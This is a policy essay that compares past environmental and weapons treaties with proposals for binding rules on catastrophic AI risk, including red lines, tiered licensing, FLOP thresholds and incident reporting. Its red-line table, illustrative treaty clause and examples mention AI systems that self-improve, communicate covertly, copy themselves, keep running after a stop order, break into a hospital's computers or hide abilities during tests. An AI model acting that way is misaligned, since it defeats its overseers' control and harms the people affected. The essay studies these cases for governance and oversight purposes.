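The Paris Agreement of December 2015 was the first climate treaty to set a shared temperature goal, which is to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each party decides its own contribution, must submit a new one every five years, and must report on progress. Missing its target does not by itself put a party in breach of the agreement, and the compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

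Kyoto bound a few dozen countries to specific cuts, while Paris binds nearly every country to a procedure, so the later text is not simply stronger. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey written in 2019, thought Paris was unlikely to limit warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C, partly because of its weak compliance mechanisms. A defender of the framework can reply that without it there might have been no common reporting or goal. That seems right, but the framework is still a much smaller success than the ozone treaties.

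### Biological weapons: a ban without a check

Unlike the other two, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set a firm main duty from the start. Its members must never develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But it has no system for checking that they comply. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that a member that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia can veto such an investigation.

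The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a massive weapons programme anyway. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a secret weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the weapons work in 1992. The Arms Control Association later argued that if inspectors had been able to demand access, Moscow would have had to refuse openly, and the attention might have slowed its programme.

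Members began negotiating a protocol with declarations and on-site visits in 1995. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had supported using it as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the United States rejected it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001):

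1. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. Chemical weapons are easier to police because their ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment.
2. Inspectors could therefore visit only a sample of a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.
3. The visits could expose business secrets and defence research, with almost no chance of finding a hidden programme.

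According to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even with American support, because they needed consensus and several states wanted incompatible things. Russia proposed setting quantities of germs that a laboratory could hold without suspicion, which Ward thinks would have sheltered illegal work. Iran and others wanted to end export controls on biological equipment. Ward may be right that the final bargaining would have been hard, but the United States withdrew its support before this could be tested.

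The other governments could have finished the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention without the United States, as governments had decided to do with Kyoto that same week. *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen 2001) reports that they chose not to "do a Kyoto". At a review conference that December, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce such threats. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp counted three staff supporting the convention, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had about 500.

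The Biological Weapons Convention is the critics' strongest example. Its firm ban had no verification system and did not lead to one, and it reassured governments that had disarmed while the Soviet Union had not. Its defenders can point out that open support for biological weapons has almost disappeared, and that the ban may have contributed to this.

### What separated the successes from the failures?

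Five conditions stand out when the cases are set side by side. The last column applies them to frontier AI.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable threshold | Yes, tonnes of each chemical | Yes for emissions, late for "dangerous" | No, legality depends on purpose | For computing power, not for dangerous abilities |
| Few producers | Yes | No | No, thousands of laboratories | Yes for training, no for copies |
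| Available substitutes | Not at first, on sale from 1988 | Some, but long expensive | None, since the same equipment has peaceful uses | No proven way to make highly autonomous AI controllable |
| Support from the leading state | Yes | United States stayed out of Kyoto | United States rejected the protocol | United States rejects global rules |
| Scheduled next negotiation | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2001 | Meetings, but no treaty talks |

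A schedule can't explain the differences, because governments had one in all three cases. American support and a small number of producers each fit the results, but the ozone case had both and the other two had neither, so these cases cannot show which mattered more.

The conditions also influence one another. In the ozone case, the prospect of regulation created a market for CFC substitutes. DeSombre corrects the common assumption that ozone was easy because these substitutes already existed. DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when the Montreal talks were under way. That year an industry group still expected no fully satisfactory alternative in the foreseeable future. Two years later, companies announced substitutes at competitive prices for some uses.

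American support had a similar origin. US companies expected strict rules at home and preferred international ones that would bind their foreign competitors too. DeSombre adds that the countries most worried about ozone loss had also done the most damage, so they could do a lot by regulating their own industries.

She also warns against drawing easy lessons, since the chemicals were few, manufactured and mostly industrial. The International Science Council, reporting work by the scholars Charles Sabel and David Victor, makes the same concession about climate. But Sabel and Victor think the institutions deserve more credit because they encouraged industries to experiment and monitored the results.

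### Which conditions hold for AI?

Regulating frontier AI resembles the ozone case while developers are training a model and the biological weapons case once the model is in use. Training takes place at a few companies and uses a measurable amount of computing power. But whether a use is dangerous depends partly on the user's purpose, as in laboratory work, and inspectors could not visit every user of a model with published weights. Mahley's objection about business secrets would apply at both stages.

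DuPont's experience makes the lack of a substitute less discouraging. A credible prospect of limits might push companies to spend more on making AI controllable, because only controllable systems would have a market. But the comparison is imperfect, because destroying ozone was not part of what made CFCs useful, so chemists could remove the harm and keep the useful properties. Customers pay for an AI agent's ability to plan and act without help, and that ability is part of what makes losing control of the agent dangerous. The safe version might therefore be a less capable product.

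American support is the condition most clearly missing. The ozone case suggests that domestic rules can come first and make a country's companies want international ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have already asked for common standards. But the American framework of June 2026 is voluntary, so their American competitors have little reason to want foreign companies under rules that they do not face themselves.

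AI also lacks the binding treaty with a membership that all three precedents had from the beginning. The Vienna Convention was vague, but it created a conference of its parties with the power to adopt protocols. The Global Dialogue has no such power. The closest equivalent to Vienna is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It binds its parties, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and comes from outside the UN.

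By this comparison, the wording on AI is at an earlier stage than the wording on ozone was in 1985. It may still be a first step toward binding rules, but those who hold that view need to say what the second step is and who has agreed to take it.

Three cases cannot settle whether general wording leads to binding rules. They are famous because governments produced a treaty in each, so they leave out the many declarations that led to nothing and probably make general wording look more effective than it is. A fuller sample would include the autonomous weapons talks, which already have a framework treaty but still no protocol on the subject, and binding rules that had no vague predecessor. Two of the three cases also concern pollution, which accumulates and can be measured each year, while a loss of control over AI might happen once, without a visible trend beforehand.

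### How well does existing law cover catastrophes?

Rhodes and Kemp mapped international governance for eight hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and AI, and for two underlying problems, inequality and ecological collapse.

Their main finding is that a treaty can exist without being effective. International law covers risks such as climate change and nuclear weapons, but usually inadequately, because the institutions lack clear means of enforcement. Of the environmental problems they examined, they described only ozone depletion as "effectively governed". No central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response.

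A 2019 survey commissioned by the Global Challenges Foundation placed AI among the neglected hazards. At the time, no international law directly governed the development of AI with roughly human-level abilities, and companies and groups of experts had filled the space. Governments still haven't adopted a global treaty on frontier AI, so the legal gap remains. The foundation's 2026 report also finds global governance increasingly inadequate for such threats. Its chapter on AI is about military uses, according to the Planetary Security Initiative's *Global Challenges Foundation's (GCF) Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* (2026).

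Even well-developed regimes can fail to cover the worst cases. Rhodes and Kemp point out that climate agreements deal with average warming and have no mechanism for a rapid response if the climate approaches a tipping point. They suggest research into "tail risk treaties", under which governments would quickly strengthen their response when agreed warning signs appeared.

The idea of stricter duties that apply only after a warning sign appears was meant mainly for environmental risks, but it could suit AI. A government that doubts the danger could sign without giving up much, because it would expect the stricter duties never to apply. If a warning sign did appear, governments would have to agree that it had, and those with the leading developers would have the strongest reason to deny it.

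## What would an operative provision on catastrophic AI risk contain?

An operative provision on catastrophic AI risk would specify who must act, what they must do, when the duty applies and who checks compliance. Of the five main proposals for a global agreement, only a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence defines all four, and its drafters concede that governments lack the will to adopt it. The two proposals with the most prominent backers, a call for red lines and Guterres's framework for managing AI risks, leave most of the terms to later talks. A duty to report serious incidents would be easier to define and check than a limit on AI models, and a group of governments could adopt it without waiting for the United States or China.

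### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, a few paragraphs long, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It calls for lines that are verifiable, build on existing rules and corporate promises, and hold every provider of advanced AI to shared thresholds. It mentions engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the growing difficulty of controlling AI, but it does not propose any red lines itself, so people with very different fears could sign it.

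In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss what the lines might be. The Future Society, a non-profit that helped launch the call, summarises their ideas in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The ideas had notable support but not full consensus. The table lists some of the proposed lines and assesses how well an outsider could check each one.

| Subject | Red line discussed | Could an outsider check it? |
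|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | No AI system may update its own weights without people in control | Only with access to the developer's systems |
| Resources | No advanced model may have direct access to the hardware it runs on, or to large financial or cloud services | Partly, by auditing permissions |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No AI system may give information that helps make them | Partly, by trying to obtain such help |
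| Hidden messages | No model may communicate secretly with other systems | Hardly, since the messages are designed to escape notice |
| Persuasion | No public release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" | Not until people agree how to measure it |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI system may be able to launch one by itself | Only with access to military command systems |

Many participants warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification. Some noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. Participants expected governments to avoid binding international constraints, and broadly preferred to put red lines into public purchasing, financing and sector rules first. For weapons of mass destruction, several wanted to rely on existing treaties and have courts interpret their bans to cover AI.

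By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Paris Call of November is the closest they have come, but it is voluntary and prohibits no model or behaviour outright.

### A treaty with four tiers

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a general treaty with separate protocols, much like the ozone and climate treaties. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The first protocol would deal with global risks to public safety, including loss of control over AI. It would mainly require each state to prevent anyone under its effective control from building or using an AI system that puts the public worldwide at unacceptable risk, though the international community could authorise exceptions.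 States would also have to enforce common standards and cooperate with verification.

The restrictions depend on which of four tiers a system falls into:

1. **Negligible risk:** no common restrictions.
2. **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under global standards. The conditions might include outside safety tests and protection of the model's weights against theft.
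3. **Tolerable risk:** only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system, so that competitors have no reason to cut corners.
4. **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop the system until better controls reduce the risk.

A political council would set the boundaries between tiers and decide on sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the standards and monitor states, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

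The same treaty could impose light or drastic restrictions, depending on how AI develops. If AI progressed slowly and safety methods improved, few systems would leave the lower tiers. If AI progressed quickly and nobody learned to control it, even the joint laboratory would not train the strongest models. A government that doubts the danger might sign because it expects the restrictions to stay light, though it would also be accepting tier boundaries that a council could move later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary and acknowledge that monitoring and enforcement need more work.

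### A roadmap for the Global Dialogue

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggest in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that governments use the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with six annexes. Annex I would be a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, with common tests, shared categories of risk, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements. The Scientific Panel and national regulators would develop it together. The other annexes would cover information integrity, access to infrastructure, AI in public administration, compatible regulations and coordination between institutions.

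Test results that governments can compare would be useful for defining a trigger. But Camelli and de Mooij do not specify what a developer or a state must do when a model fails a test, so Annex I would provide a method of measurement but would not yet set a limit.

The plan also fits poorly with the two bodies it relies on, the Panel and the Dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij want the Panel to recommend benchmarks for developing and deploying models responsibly, although its mandate is non-prescriptive. They describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", yet they want the process to end with a negotiated text for the General Assembly. They allow 24 months: six to set the scope, twelve to explore the subjects and six to write the text. Even if work had begun when they published the plan in January 2026, it would end in January 2028, eight months after the last session in the Dialogue's current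 mandate. The process was to begin with governments endorsing the six annexes, but the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs listed in July do not include an evaluation framework for frontier AI.

### Guterres's framework

The AI Risk Management Framework that Guterres wants states to develop within a year would be "globally inclusive and principles-based", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. UN News lists six elements:

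- safety measures that all countries share
- similar methods of testing
- safeguards and standards that are easy to understand
- a minimum of transparency
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for countries that could not apply the rest alone

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework is not a treaty or a regulation, HeadTopics reported. In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill said countries would make different choices but could share some features, such as comparable evaluations, common terms and openness about serious incidents and near misses. They might also use insurance to cover remaining risks.

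As described, the framework would not bind any state or company. A government could make parts of it compulsory at home, but it can already do that without the framework. Gill also said the framework should be more than "nice words", and its independent oversight is meant to ensure this. Officials have not said who the overseers would be or whether they could enter a laboratory. Even without rules to enforce, overseers could compare countries and publish the results, which might embarrass a government into acting.

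Gill named three meetings in 2027 at which governments could take up these ideas: the Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the G20 summit in Manchester. The G20 summit is in December, after Guterres's one-year deadline.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, until it can be done safely. The draft measures AI training by the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used. The figures below come from MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

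| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²² FLOP | Inspectors monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Running a cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | The treaty covers the cluster |

Somebody with a cluster just small enough to escape the treaty could not cross the main limit quickly. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 of these chips would need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, they would need almost two years to reach the banned level. The separate limit on further training addresses models whose weights are already public. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but governments could stop large modifications to them.

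The main limit would reverse progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum.

Parties would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. In the published version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe that these measures would be enough if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could make them less effective.

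The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Actor | Duty | Trigger | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call | Governments | Agree on red lines and enforce them on AI providers | Not defined | "Robust enforcement", by nobody in particular |
| CIGI protocol | States | Prevent unacceptable systems and license risky ones | The system's risk tier, with no figures | An international agency |
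| NYU roadmap, Annex I | Governments, regulators and the Panel | Build common tests and disclosure rules | Disclosure thresholds, not defined | Not specified |
| Guterres's framework | Member states | Develop the framework within a year | None | Independent oversight, by nobody in particular |
| MIRI treaty | States that join | Monitor or stop large training runs and ban dangerous research | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Chip tracking and inspections |

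### One duty written three ways

The three drafts below are the author's illustrations, and no government or UN body has proposed them. They all deal with reporting serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. The first is general wording:

> The General Assembly, noting with concern that advanced artificial intelligence systems may act outside human control, encourages States and other stakeholders to share information on serious incidents, as appropriate.

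The second is a process commitment:

> The General Assembly requests the Secretary-General to convene an expert group, open to all States, to propose by 30 June 2028 a definition of a serious loss-of-control incident and a common form for reporting such incidents, and decides to consider the proposal at its eighty-third session.

The third is an operative provision, written as part of a treaty:

> 1. Each Party shall by law require any company that develops or runs an AI system in its territory to notify the national authority within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident.
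> 2. A serious incident is one in which an AI system, without permission from the people responsible for it, (a) enters a computer system that belongs to someone else, (b) copies itself to computers outside those assigned to it, or (c) continues to run for more than ten minutes after an order to stop.
> 3. Within a further 48 hours, the Party shall notify the Agency and every State where the incident affected a computer system. In the notice, the Party shall report what happened and whether the AI system has stopped, but it may withhold technical details that would help an attacker.
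> 4. The Agency may inspect the company's records of an incident, on its own initiative or at the request of an affected State. Each year it shall publish the names of Parties that failed to report.

| Version | What a state must do | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | Nothing that anyone could show it had failed to do | Nothing |
| Process commitment | Consider a proposal in 2028, and send an expert before then if it wishes | Nothing |
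| Operative provision | Pass a law, staff an authority, send notices within 48 hours and admit inspectors | Report within 24 hours and open its records |

Suppose an AI agent run by a company in California breaks into a hospital's records in Nairobi on a Monday, and the company notices at noon on Tuesday. Under the general wording, the company could keep quiet without either government breaking its commitment. Under the process commitment, a Kenyan expert who heard about the break-in could raise it as an example in the expert group. Under the operative provision, if the United States had joined the treaty, the company would have to tell the American authority by noon on Wednesday, and the United States would have to tell Kenya and the Agency by noon on Friday.

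The draft's 24-hour deadline starts when the company learns of the incident. This leaves a large loophole, because a company that doesn't monitor its agents would rarely have anything to report. A better version would say "learned or should have learned" and require companies to keep logs. The draft also leaves out near misses, such as an agent that engineers stop just before it escapes. Xinhua reported that Guterres wants countries to share these, and they could be the most useful warnings. But reporting each one within a day would probably overwhelm a small authority, so a yearly summary might be better.

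### Where to set the trigger

A developer can estimate how much computing power training will use before it starts, so a threshold based on computing power can apply before a dangerous model exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. People disagree about which computing power to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add the computing power used for later improvements and for running the model.

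The proposals disagree even more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. The ban on training begins at 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's proposal, at 10²⁵ in one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10²⁷ in Miotti's and in Aguirre's, a thousand times higher than in MIRI's. The latter two would also regulate training from 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under MIRI's proposal but below every training threshold in the other three.

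MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges fundamental uncertainty about how much computing power would be dangerous. The notes to an earlier version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, explain that its numbers are best guesses, included to make the text more concrete.

A further objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²³ in a little over three years. The usual reply is to let experts adjust the limit, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-depleting chemicals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would let an international agency lower it. Lowering the limit keeps it useful, but each reduction would affect more universities and small companies,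 and eventually the agency would be policing ordinary computers.

A trigger could instead depend on what a model can do. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration in September 2026 want governments to meet when AI systems cross capability thresholds but do not specify any, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Capability thresholds are closer to the danger than a count of calculations. However, the Scientific Panel has warned that a model that recognises a test could hide its abilities.

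Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the decision on risk itself, and suggest other industries as a guide. Nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Governments would need a much stricter limit for a global catastrophe. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 800 million people, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year. Scientists cannot yet measure AI risk with anything like the precision a stricter limit would require. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. That would give developers a reason to improve the measurements, but it would also give the most worried experts great influence over what others may build.

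Using an incident as the trigger avoids most of these problems, because inspectors can establish whether an AI agent entered a hospital's computers without predicting anything. But this trigger comes late, so it suits a duty to report better than a duty to halt, unless governments are willing to wait for harm before they stop a model.

### Checking without exposing secrets

Inspectors need access to information that may be valuable to a competitor or an enemy. MIRI's draft would let them examine the data used in monitored training runs, with logs and other safeguards to protect trade secrets, health records and classified information. Logs can record who opened a file, but that person will still know what was in it.

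Aguirre's plan would let inspectors see less, because the chips would report their computing use to both the organisation responsible for them and the international agency. The agency could work out the size of a training run from the total without learning the method. But the total would not show whether the model is safe, and a government would have to trust reporting technology that might come from a rival.

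The London participants favoured a technique called a cryptographic commitment. Before release, a developer would record its test results and publish a code derived from them. The code would not reveal the results, but it would no longer match if the developer changed the record. After an accident, inspectors could demand the original record and check it against the code, though a match wouldn't show that the tests were sound.

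They also discussed licensing private certifiers to check models against safety levels set by governments. Few states have enough experts to do this themselves, and certifiers could sign confidentiality agreements. But a certifier whose income depends on a few large developers may be reluctant to fail one. A government could reduce this risk by assigning certifiers itself and withdrawing licences from careless ones.

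Military secrets are harder to protect, because armies and civilians may use the same models and data centres. The participants expected governments and companies to cite national security to avoid red lines, and a treaty that exempted all military systems would make this easier. The illustrative clause's narrower exemption lets a state withhold technical details but not the fact that an incident occurred. A government whose army had lost control of an AI agent might still say nothing, so the clause also lets an affected state, which may notice the break-in first, ask for an inspection. The suspected state could refuse to cooperate, but it would have to do so openly.

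The Agency in the illustration does not exist. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest building on existing bodies where possible. This would save time, but a UN body whose mandate covers only non-military AI could not handle every report.

### Reaching private developers

A treaty would apply to companies only through national laws, and its wording would determine which state is responsible. Suppose an American company runs an agent on rented servers in Ireland. The illustrative clause covers companies that develop or run an AI system in a state's territory, so both countries might have to require a report of an incident. Duplicate reports would be a minor nuisance, but a gap between the two countries' laws could mean that nobody has to report the incident.

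One objection is that companies have already promised to do much of this. At the White House in September 2026, they pledged internal monitoring of their models, a team to verify it, outside auditors and independent board oversight, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", but companies have missed voluntary commitments before, including those made at Seoul. The pledges do make legislation easier, because a government could turn them into law and tell companies it was only asking them to keep their word.

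The London participants similarly suggested that regulators measure companies against their own published safety policies. Governments would then not have to write technical standards at the start. But this approach would penalize the companies with the most demanding policies and give every company a reason to weaken its own, so governments would also need to set a legal minimum.

Companies might also threaten to withdraw from countries with strict rules. The threat is credible if the rules set up an expensive licensing system, but less so if they only require a short notice after an incident. Governments could put duties on providers of computing power. Aguirre proposes that organisations responsible for large amounts of it report to national and international authorities, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose licensing them. That would cover big training runs even if a developer tried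 to hide them. It would do little about a published model running on someone's own machine, where the only operator able to report an incident might be the person who caused it, and the best hope would be a report from a victim.

### Starting without the United States or China

Writers who agree that AI needs international rules disagree about whether to wait for the United States and China. The Indian Express argues that a regime cannot succeed without China, whose open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* argues that middle powers such as India, Brazil and Canada can't wait, because each rival can use the other's progress as an excuse.

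The Indian Express cites the UN's talks on cybersecurity. An expert group first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 norms, which are still voluntary. The article concludes that the main adversaries must take part and that slow talks by consensus cannot keep up with AI. These two lessons are hard to combine, since including the adversaries is much of what makes the talks slow.

Whether to wait for both powers depends on the duty. A halt like MIRI's needs both, because the companies at the frontier would carry on even if thirty other countries stopped training large models. A reporting duty can start with fewer countries and becomes more useful as each new one joins. Participating countries could require every company that sells AI in their markets to report serious incidents, including those that happen elsewhere.

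Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of access to markets. Washington might treat such a condition as a trade barrier, and companies could keep their newest models out of the countries that imposed it. Barbados could not take that risk alone. A group that included the European Union, Canada and Australia would be in a much stronger position, because few developers could afford to lose all those customers.

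Aguirre would put pressure on countries outside the agreement by restricting their access to advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol's ban on imports from non-parties is a partial precedent. But chip controls work only if the countries that make the chips take part, and Aguirre's plan begins with an agreement among the United States, China and those countries. Middle powers could not use the plan against the United States or China.

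Any group of states that goes first should avoid the consensus rule that lets one country block the talks on autonomous weapons. A reporting treaty could instead take effect once, say, twenty states had ratified it. States that stayed out would not be bound by it, but they could not stop it from taking effect for the others.

MIRI advises against smaller first steps. In the notes to its earlier draft, it argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. If that is right, a duty to report incidents is far too little. But a government that isn't persuaded by this argument won't agree to a halt, and reports of serious incidents are among the few things that might change its mind.
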